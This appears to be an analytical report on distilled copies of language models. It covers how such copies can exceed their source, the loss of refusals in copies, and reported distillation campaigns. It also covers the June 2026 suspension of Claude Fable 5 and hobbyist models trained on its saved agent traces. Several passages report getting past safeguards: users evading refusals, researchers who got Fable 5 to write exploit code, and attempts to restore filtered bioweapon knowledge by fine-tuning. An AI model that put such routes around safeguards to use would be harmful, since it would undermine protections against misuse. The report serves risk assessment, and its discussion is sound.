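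Copiers usually start from a capable open-weight model, trained on much of the same internet text as the source, rather than from random weights. The finished copy combines the abilities the source showed in its answers with those the starting model already had, including abilities that neither model shows in ordinary use. For example, if the source refused every question about nerve agents, its outputs would directly teach the copy very little about them. But the starting model may already contain some knowledge of nerve agents, and training it on the source's programming answers is unlikely to remove that knowledge.

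The reason for recalling a model affects how much dangerous ability its distilled copies are likely to have gained from it. If the developer was worried about an ability that the model consistently refused to show, the copies should have gained relatively little of it from the model. But if users were getting past the refusals, a copier could have collected the same answers that alarmed the developer.

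This evidence is limited. The models tested were thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, and English and Korean are easier to separate than most abilities. Ordinary and dangerous chemistry, for example, require overlapping skills, so a student model that learns ordinary chemistry has part of what it needs for dangerous chemistry.

### Behaviour and safeguards

The outputs can also carry more than a reader would notice. The follow-up cites research on "subliminal learning", in which a source model passes a behavioural trait to a student through apparently unrelated text, and argues that this happens only when the two share the same starting weights. Tang and Yen, however, found a trait that passed between models with different starting weights.

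Tang and Yen made two variants of Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people to finish a task and one that tended to avoid it. The two were about equally good at academic questions (74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro). Both answered the same reasoning questions to produce training data for student models. The data contained only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen then gave the students workplace scenarios in which a goal conflicted with someone's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 59% of them after training on the cautious variant's answers, and in 31% after training on the other variant's.

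Given the same preceding text, the two variants would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of the training shrank the difference between the students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the difference. Variants of a Mistral model passed the trait on more weakly, and the Granite students trained on their answers barely differed.

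The source model's refusals did not transfer consistently to its copies. On HarmBench, a standard test of refusal, the unmodified Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of harmful requests. After training on its answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% and Granite with 9%. On SORRY-Bench, another such test, the source complied with 29%, the Qwen copy with 49% and the Granite copy with 25%. The two copies ended up with very different safeguards despite sharing a source, which suggests that the starting model mattered more than the source.

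A distilled copy can lack the source model's refusals because those appear in the source's outputs only when somebody asks questions it refuses, and a copier who wants programming ability asks about programming. Other safeguards, such as filters and account bans, run on the developer's machines and are not in the model's weights.

The copy's holder can try to add safeguards, but this does not always work. When Tang and Yen used supervised fine-tuning to train the Qwen copy on safety data, its compliance with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 49% to 77%, and its accuracy on unseen MMLU-Pro questions fell from 55% to 42%. Training it on pairs of better and worse responses cut compliance to 31% with no loss of accuracy.

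Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the source model's safeguards. This is reasonable to expect for the developer's own filters and for refusals that the copier never collected, but Anthropic gives no test results from a copy to support the prediction.

### The reported campaigns

In a post dated 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies mainly targeted programming, reasoning and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which would supply a reward for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic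 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it said, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Later reports gave larger figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June 2026 letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. On 10 September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its distillation cases involved a model of the Claude Fable or Mythos class. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a news story about the disclosure, puts the number of laboratories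 at seven and attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. This third-hand figure is over five times the one in the June letter.

The US government made similar accusations the same month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

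All these figures come from the accusers. Anthropic sells a product that competes with the accused firms' models, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The agencies' advisory is some corroboration, but the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. HK01's *阿里被指發動「蒸餾攻擊」 Anthropic促美政府阻華企攻擊行為*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the company declined to comment. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. He called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic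 agrees that it is common but objects to it being done without permission.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability was gained, even if every count is right, because an exchange can be a one-line reply or a long piece of programming. Anthropic describes resellers that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so the total also depends on someone's judgment about which exchanges to include.

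More exchanges don't necessarily produce a better copy. Tang and Yen's student models gained as much as 21 points on unseen questions from answers to at most 16,364 questions, and Liu and colleagues saw the largest benefit from distillation at 10,000 examples. Judging by these results, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of MiniMax's 13 million, could teach a model a good deal if they were well chosen, and the last several million of MiniMax's could have added almost nothing.

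Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Checking this for MiniMax would require calculating the gap recovered, which depends on the score of MiniMax's model before it trained on any of Claude's outputs. Outsiders can test only the released model, whose score reflects everything MiniMax did to it. If that model came close to Claude at programming, Claude's answers might explain nearly all of the improvement or very little of it, and a count of 13 million exchanges is compatible with both.

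## How a copy can come to exceed its source

A distilled copy need not stay as distillation left it. Its holder can go on training it with data or rewards that don't come from the source, and a recall does nothing to prevent this. In the earlier example, the starting model scored 40, the source 80 and the copy 64. If further training lifts the copy to 84, then

gap recovered = (84 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 1.1

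and the copy exceeds its source on that test. Researchers have reported several real cases. Most concern mathematics or programming, and some of them shrink a good deal on inspection.

### What counts as exceeding

A copy exceeds its source on a particular set of tasks if it scores higher than a particular version of the source when both are given the same number of attempts and the same computation per answer. Changing the tasks, the version of the source, the number of attempts or the computation per answer can reverse the result.

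Whether a copy exceeds its source depends most on the choice of tasks, because a copy can outperform its source at contest programming and do worse at nearly everything else. Averaging over several subjects doesn't solve this, since whoever picks the tests also decides how much each subject counts.

The number of attempts allowed can affect which model scores higher, because one model may solve fewer problems than another but solve them more reliably. Suppose a test has ten problems. The copy always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, while the source has a 70% chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the copy scores 80% and the source scores 70% on average. With five attempts per problem, where one right answer is enough, the copy still scores 80%, but the source's average rises to 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

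Extra computation can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia model with 14 billion weights. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the model fixed 43.1% in a single attempt and 53.8% when given more computation per bug. A copy could therefore outscore a source that is the better model if the copy were given more computation.

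Whether a copy exceeds its source also depends on which version of the source it is compared with. The original January 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 70.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the updated R1-0528, released that May, scored 87.5%. A copy scoring 75% would exceed the original but fall well short of the update. A recalled version stays the same, so a copy has unlimited time to surpass it, but the developer's next model becomes a new target. The recall also makes the comparison harder to check, because outsiders can no longer run the source with more attempts or on a new test and must rely on existing scores.

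### Why the source is not a ceiling

A copy can become better than its source. The source limits the copy only if the copy learned everything from it, which is almost never the case. The starting model learned from an enormous body of text before it was trained on any of the source's answers, and whoever holds the finished copy can train it further on whatever else is available.

Even a copy trained only on its source's answers could sometimes outperform the source, because a large collection of those answers can contain better information than any single one.

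### Getting past the source without new data

**Averaging out errors.** In the example of Australia's capital, the source gave Canberra a probability of 0.7. If its software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the source is right 70% of the time. A student that copied the probabilities exactly, but always gave the most probable token, would be right every time. Researchers who trained chess models on the games of weaker players called this "transcendence". The players blunder in different ways, so a model that keeps to its most probable moves can play better than any of them.

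In the capital-city case, anyone running the source could easily get the same advantage by setting it to give its most probable token. But a copier can make such gains permanent by asking the source each question several times and training only on the majority answer. This removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but reinforces those the source makes consistently. If the source is right 60% of the time, a majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, even if all the wrong answers agree. If it is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

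**Extrapolation.** *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) introduces ExOPD, a form of on-policy distillation that pushes the student further in whatever direction the source already differs from a reference model. If the reference is the starting model, with probability S(v) for token v, the student's target becomes

target(v) ∝ S(v) × ( P(v) / S(v) )^λ

At λ = 1, the target equals the source's probability P(v). At λ = 1.25, the value Fang and colleagues used to test the method, the target for Canberra rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and that for Sydney falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The student ends up assigning the right answer a higher probability than its source did.

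This assumes that the source's differences from the starting model are improvements. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ExOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation in four of five pairings of source and student, and did worse by 6 points in the fifth. It never produced a student with a higher average than its source.

**Abilities the student already had.** Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained language models from scratch on a mixture of ordinary text and a source's probabilities. Their student had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens. One source had the same size and amount of training, and differed only in its random seed. Learning from this source raised the student's average score over 15 tests by 1.5% compared with training on text alone, which is a little over half a point on a score of about 40. Lu and Liu compare this with Born-Again Networks, a 2018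 result in image recognition in which a student also gained from a source no more capable than itself.

A student can also gain from a source weaker than itself, which researchers call the weak-to-strong case. In one experiment, a source with 0.7 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, was worse than the student on every measure. It still improved the student's test average by 1.3%, though it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. The student finished well above this source mainly because it would have been better even without the source's help.

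These gains are small and slightly inflated, because Lu and Liu tried six mixtures and reported the best one for each measure. The student also kept learning from ordinary text, and it generally did worse when it learned from the source alone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that knowledge from elsewhere lets a copy exceed its source, but it is weak evidence that the source's outputs alone can.

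### An 8-billion-weight student that passed its source

Fang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 into Qwen3-8B. The student's average on six mathematics tests rose from 37.03% to 76.11%, passing the source's 73.82%. That gain equals 106% of the initial gap between the two models, compared with 78% for ordinary on-policy distillation of the same pair.

Ordinary on-policy distillation changes the student most where it and the source disagree most. Fang and colleagues found that the average disagreement was 3.5 times as large on style tokens, such as "finally" or a formatting mark, as on mathematical tokens, so much of the training goes into copying the source's style. They instead set the strength of each change by comparing the student with its own version from before fine-tuning, to see which tokens fine-tuning had made it favour. Training strengthened a preference only when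 the source leaned the same way, and otherwise left it alone. It used no answer key or reward.

Without the veto, every answer from a smaller student shrank to a handful of tokens, and the student scored zero on all six tests. So the source contributed something the student lacked, even though training mostly amplified what the student already had.

Whether the student really overtook its source is less clear.

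| Test | Problems | Starting model | Copy | Source | Copy minus source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 26.46% | 80.42% | 77.08% | +3.34 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.42% | 68.96% | 60.00% | +8.96 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 15.42% | 67.50% | 72.29% | −4.79 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 10.83% | 48.75% | 42.50% | +6.25 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 66.72% | 97.34% | 95.31% | +2.03 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 82.35% | 93.70% | 95.74% | −2.04 |

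Each model answered the 660 problems 16 times, giving 10,560 answers per model. Luck in sampling those answers is unlikely to explain the 2.29-point margin, because the standard error of the difference in averages (the typical size of a chance error) would be at most about 1 point if both models were rerun on the same problems.

But the 10,560 answers are repeated attempts at only 660 problems, and four of the six tests have just 30 each. The last column swings between −4.79 and +8.96, with a standard deviation of 5.10. Treating the six tests as a sample of the mathematics tests one might have chosen gives

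standard error = 5.10 / √6 = 2.08

so the margin is barely larger than its own standard error. Counting every problem equally, instead of every test, puts the source ahead by 89.8% to 89.0%. Fang and colleagues also report only one training run per pairing, and the student beat its source's average in only one pairing of the five. The fair reading is that the copy drew level with its source at contest mathematics.

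Even that comparison depends on the computation allowed per answer. Fang and colleagues ran the student in its "non-thinking" mode, in which it doesn't write a long reasoning trace before answering. Wang and colleagues list scores of 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025 for the same model, Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode and without any distillation. The distilled copy scored 80.42% and 68.96%. The student could already do nearly as well in thinking mode, and distillation largely taught it to do so without being switched into that mode. The student also does more arithmetic per token than its source, despite having fewer weights, because the source uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

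*Train4Merge* (2026) also used on-policy distillation and reports some very large values of the gap recovered. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, a source trained with reinforcement learning scored 84.19% and its student 91.51%, which gives a gap recovered of 2.63. This is high partly because the source was only about 4.5 points better than the starting model. Another source, made by supervised fine-tuning, scored higher (88.52%) but produced a slightly weaker student (90.68%). On agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, the student of the fine-tuned source recovered only 0.44 of the gap. *Train4Merge* reports each student at its best point in training, which favours the students, but this probably doesn't explain all of the first student's 7-point lead over its source on Geo3K.

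### Further training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a more dependable way for a copy to exceed its source, because an automatic check can reward correct answers to problems the source would have gotten wrong. The copy's holder needs only problems and a way to check answers, and both remain available after the source is recalled.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The team collected mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with unit tests, had the model attempt each one 16 times (32 times later in training), and rewarded the attempts that passed. Many such systems penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, but the team dropped this penalty after finding that it held back later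 gains.

Wang and colleagues did something similar with a newer source and a smaller student. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on data whose programming answers all came from R1-0528, then applied reinforcement learning to one subject at a time.

| Copy and test | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 32B, AIME 2024 | 72.9% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Skywork 32B, AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
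| Skywork 32B, LiveCodeBench | 57.2% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| Nemotron 14B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 14B, LiveCodeBench Pro, medium | 7.0% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Nemotron 14B, AIME 2025 | 81.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Nemotron 14B, SWE-bench Verified | 34.5% | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| Nemotron 14B, MMLU-Pro | 76.0% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Nemotron 14B, GPQA-Diamond | 68.3% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

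The Skywork copy scored higher than the original R1 on both mathematics tests with about a twentieth as many weights. It still scored lower than R1 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, though it closed two-thirds of the remaining gap. Its leads in mathematics are small. An AIME test has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.4 points is less than one problem and a lead of 3.3 points is one. The improvement from reinforcement learning is a more reliable finding because it is much larger than the lead over R1. The copy would have scored 14 points lower than R1-0528 on AIME 2025.

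The Nemotron copy reversed the pattern, beating its source, R1-0528, at contest programming but falling short in mathematics. It scored 1.3 to 5 points higher on all four sets of contest problems that Wang and colleagues used. The sets overlap somewhat, but four wins are still better evidence than a single narrow one. An 8-billion-weight version trained in the same way nearly matched R1-0528 on LiveCodeBench.

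Another model that started from R1's outputs is DeepScaleR, which Michael Luo and colleagues built in 2025 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight distilled copy. They claimed in the title of their announcement that it surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview, but they made no such claim about R1, its source. A headline that a small copy "beats" a famous model may refer to a model weaker than the copy's source, in which case it doesn't show whether the copy has surpassed that source.

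Developers test their own models, and independent tests do not always reproduce the gains they report. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models made by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-weight copy. One team had reported gains of 10–15% that the retest could not reproduce. Two other models also showed no significant improvement over the copy they started from. Two more improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, a sign that their training had fitted the older test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. The retest covers very small models from early 2025, and training recipes have improved since. It does not contradict the Skywork or Nemotron results, but it is a good reason to wait for independent measurements before relying on a two-point margin.

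The 2026 successors perform better in absolute terms but are weaker evidence that a copy can exceed its source. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model partly on answers from two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then used reinforcement learning in many more fields. The model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the world finals of a university programming contest. They report that the only open-weight model to have reached that standard in both olympiads before was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, one of their sources. But their main results don't include the sources' scores, so they don't show whether the copy outperformed any of them.

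*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning. Claude, Codex and Grok produced a set of programming problems with answers, which the researchers used to train models that could already program. Fine-tuning on the answers made the models worse. On a standard test, a 7-billion-weight model fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on which source it imitated. On harder contest problems, imitating all three sources cut its score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to a peak of 8.8%. The contest result is very fragile because these percentages would fit a test of 68 problems, with four solved at the start, two after imitation and six at the peak. If it holds up, a copier could gain more from a source's problems than from its answers, and recalling the source would not make a file of checkable problems any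 less useful.

### Several sources, narrow fields and newer data

A copier can learn from more than one source. If one source scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in law, and another scores the reverse, a student that reaches 80 in both has a higher average than either (80 against 70), even though it beats neither in its best subject. *Learning beyond Teacher* reports a stronger result. It trained several versions of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, each in a different field, and distilled them all back into the original model. When the distillation used ExOPD, the combined student consistently outperformed every specialist. The specialists were the researchers' own models, so this is better evidence about how a holder might improve a copy than about how a copy exceeds a served model.

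Specialising helps because the holder can devote all of a copy's further training to one field, such as medical coding or one company's software, that may have been a tiny part of the source's training. Liu and colleagues tried two-stage training for fields with little data, such as translation from Assamese, for which they had 997 human examples. The student trained first on extra examples labelled by the source, then on the human ones. These students did better than those trained with the alternatives the researchers tried, but the study wasn't trying to show that the students beat the source.

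A copy can also exceed a recalled source by training on new human data. A model that nobody is training any more doesn't learn about later events, software releases or scientific results. A copy whose holder trains it on next year's journals can answer questions about them that the source would get wrong. This hardly depends on clever methods, but while it adds recent facts, it may not improve the copy's reasoning at all.

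### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do. *Residual Advantage* (2026), citing Yue and colleagues (2025) among others, adopts this view for training on ordinary budgets because the model can learn only from the successful attempts it produces.

The arithmetic of the training supports them up to a point. In the common method that He and colleagues adapted, each attempt gets a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

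advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in 16 passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to reinforce. He et al. therefore removed the problems that the starting copy always failed, along with those it always solved.

Researchers can test for new ability by giving the model many attempts before the training. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

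1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. On one view, training that raises its success rate to 50% greatly improves its one-attempt score but adds no ability it didn't already have. Nvidia's ProRL (2025), however, argued that if the training goes on for long enough, models find solutions that their starting versions did not find even with a great many attempts.

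The two positions are closer than they sound, because the chance of completing a long task is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a task has ten steps and all must go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. That could be called sharpening, since the model could already do every step, but anyone worried about what the model can do would call it a new ability.

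The dispute matters most when the user can't recognise a right answer. With an automatic checker, a person can run the untrained copy 100 times and keep whatever passes, so sharpening does little more than save money. Without one, the person can't pick out two right answers from 98 wrong ones, so a model that is right half the time is far more valuable. When a copy outscores its source after such training, the safest description is that it has become better at solving problems in one attempt. Wang and colleagues averaged single-attempt scores, as did He and colleagues, so their results do not show which model would solve more problems with 100 attempts at each.

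Distillation and reinforcement learning also make up for each other's weaknesses. A source can teach a student steps that the student would never have tried, which gives later training something to reinforce. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the two in a single training signal, keeping only the part of the source's token-by-token judgments that agrees with the automatic check. This requires a running source, so after a recall the holder would have to replace the source with another model or do the two kinds of training in sequence, as the Skywork and Nemotron teams did.

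### What the gains leave behind

The evidence suggests that training a copy to improve in one field usually does only modest harm to its other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in one field rarely damaged earlier ones, and every Nemotron row in the table above rose at least slightly. Their copy scored 11 points higher on LiveCodeBench v6 than Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba built from the same base model for general use, and 2 or 3 points lower on tool use and open-ended chat. Yang and colleagues did see losses when they trained on a wider range of tasks. They repaired them by distilling the model from its own earlier versions, each chosen because it had been best in some field. The holder of a copy can do this without the original source.

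A bigger limitation is that the copy is narrower than its source. Reinforcement learning added 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 but only 1.3 on GPQA-Diamond's graduate science questions and 1.0 on MMLU-Pro. On those last two tests, R1-0528 was still ahead by 11 and 8 points. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in their gold-medal model, which scored 8 points below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model of about the same size, on GPQA-Diamond and 19 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that their model needs more knowledge from its original training and more practice at agentic tasks.

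Two small models, neither shown to be a copy of R1, suggest how a copy can exceed its source. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker-1.5B, which outscored the original R1 on three mathematics tests with less than 1% as many weights. Its successor, presented in *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 with extra computation per answer, compared with 87.5% for R1-0528. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the same extra computation raised its score only from 70.2% to 72.9%, below R1-0528's 81.0%. A few billion weights are apparently enough for first-rate contest mathematics, but extra reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned.

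### Does missing knowledge stay missing?

A holder can try to add missing knowledge to a model by fine-tuning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard this is. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on a test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

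O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this substantially, and better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier safeguards applied after training typically failed within several hundred steps.

So missing knowledge is slow to return, but the experiment doesn't show that it stays away for good. The attempt to restore it used about one-eighteenth of 1% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. A company that had spent months building a copy could afford far more. The filtered models could also use the knowledge when it was put in front of them: given a passage that contained the answer, they did well on the questions. A copy with a search tool doesn't need to have memorised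 everything. (As O'Brien and colleagues point out, somebody who can search for the passage could also read it without the model's help.)

The result also applies only to knowledge the starting model actually lacks. If nobody filtered that model's training text, further training may only have to elicit the knowledge, which is much easier than teaching it.

### Fields without cheap checks

Mathematics and programming dominate these experiments because a computer can mark the answers. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* links recent progress in reasoning to such fields. Even in these fields, He and colleagues found that two of the checkers they tried often accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Their problem collections also included questions with missing information, such as one that asked which number was greater than 0.7 without listing any numbers. Their models had sometimes given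 the "correct" answer to faulty problems like these, perhaps because they had seen similar ones before or had guessed.

When a program can't check the answer, developers train another model to judge it. Wang and colleagues did this for general helpfulness and writing, and their 8-billion-weight copy gained nearly 18 points on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. It reached 87.9%, still below R1-0528's 95.1%. A learned judge can improve a copy a great deal, but the copy learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including where the judge is mistaken. If the source itself supplied the judgments, its opinions again limit how good the copy can become.

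Laboratory science is harder still, because checking whether a proposed experiment works can take weeks and reinforcement learning needs many thousands of checks. A holder could train on questions with known answers, but that would mainly reward the copy for remembering published results. None of the cases in which a copy passed its source involved practical laboratory work, so the results in contest mathematics are weak evidence about whether a copy could overtake a recalled model at, for example, planning the production of a pathogen.

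Computer security is closer to programming. A program can often test automatically whether an attack on software succeeded, and the holder can run these tests on private machines as many times as the budget allows. So if a developer recalls a model because of its hacking ability, the conditions that let copies surpass R1 on contest problems are largely present. A copy will have more trouble acquiring rare biological knowledge through practice alone if it didn't get that knowledge from the source or its starting model.

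## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the copies made before it

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to shut down its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. By then people had saved some of the model's outputs, which hobbyists and small companies used to train open-weight models. The case is better evidence of what happens to distilled copies when their source is shut down than of whether a copy can exceed its source, because the copiers had so few outputs to train on.

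### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain topics instead. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

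At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order, a legal limit on what a company may supply to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

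Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that Anthropic understood the government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

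Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow fault. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. If so, the shutdown removed little dangerous ability, but the evidence comes from a company that wanted to restore access to its product. Anthropic did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

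Anthropic used the word "recalling", but "suspension" fits better because the service came back. While it lasted, though, customers were no better off than after a recall. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Lacsina writes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. Because the classifier runs on Anthropic's machines, it does not affect any of the copies.

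### Sixty saved sessions

Several of the copies draw on one public collection, Glint Research's *Fable 5 Pi Agent Traces*. It contains 4,665 examples of Fable 5 working as a coding agent, using software tools to carry out programming tasks. Each example holds one action with the context and reasoning that came before it. About 81% of the actions are tool calls and the rest are text.

The collection is less varied than that number suggests, because all 4,665 examples come from 60 sessions, an average of 78 each. Examples from one session are likely to concern the same piece of software and repeat much of the same context. Tang and Yen's students, by comparison, learned from up to 16,364 separate questions. In *FabGemma*, naazimsnh02 puts the training text at 15.2 million tokens, whereas the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models.

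Fable 5 launched with a block on prompts about distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but people still saved its programming work, and the saved data then spread. CompactAI, in *Glint Research*, told another account that the account's files matched Glint Research's byte for byte, and asked it to delete them or credit the original. So several people held copies of the outputs even before anyone trained a model on them.

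### The copies' scores

The most popular copy was a hobby project, yuxinlu1's *gemma-4-12B-coder-fable5-composer2.5-v1-GGUF*. It is a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights, trained further on Python problems. Hugging Face listed 523,000 downloads for it, though, as with WizardLM-2, that is not the number of people who downloaded it.

This first version (v1) owes little to Fable 5, despite its name. Most of its training data came from another coding model, Composer 2.5, according to the maker's description, which interpolators reproduces in *gemma-4-12B-coder-fable5-composer2.5-v1-bf16*. Fable 5 supplied second attempts at the problems Composer 2.5 had got wrong, and yuxinlu1 kept only solutions that passed the problems' tests.

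Other makers relied more heavily on Fable 5. AutoTrust made *gemma4-31B-Fable-5-Distilled* by training a larger Gemma 4 on only 308 examples from the Glint Research collection. FabGemma started from the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 and used nearly all of the collection. AnkitAI made *Parable-Qwen3-4B-Claude-Fable-5-GGUF* by training a small Qwen model on sessions from both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The table gives the makers' own results, except for v1's HumanEval score, which srv-sngh measured after converting the model to run on Apple computers (*gemma-4-12B-coder-fable5-composer2.5-nvfp4*). HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, and tau2-bench telecom tests whether a model can diagnose and fix a fault using tools.

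| Copy | Starting model | Test | Starting model's result | Copy's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | Gemma 4, 31B | HumanEval | 76.8% | 92.7% |
| yuxinlu1, v1 | Gemma 4, 12B | HumanEval | Not given | 85.4% |
| yuxinlu1, v2 | Gemma 4, 12B | tau2-bench telecom | About 15% | About 55% |
| naazimsnh02 | Gemma 4, 12B | Loss on 100 saved examples | 1.580 | 0.737 |
| AnkitAI | Qwen3, 4B | Loss on unused examples | Not given | 47% lower |

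### How much of this came from Fable 5

AutoTrust's 16-point gain rests on an unequal comparison, because the copy answered with its thinking mode off and the starting model with it on. AutoTrust warns that, in the software it used to test the copy, thinking mode can use up the token allowance and return an empty answer. If that also happened to the starting model, it lost marks on problems it might have solved.

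Test settings can change a model's score by several percentage points without any further training. Under a lenient marking system, srv-sngh found that v1 scored 89.6% with reasoning on and 82.9% with it off. Under the standard marking system, v1 scored 85.4% with reasoning on.

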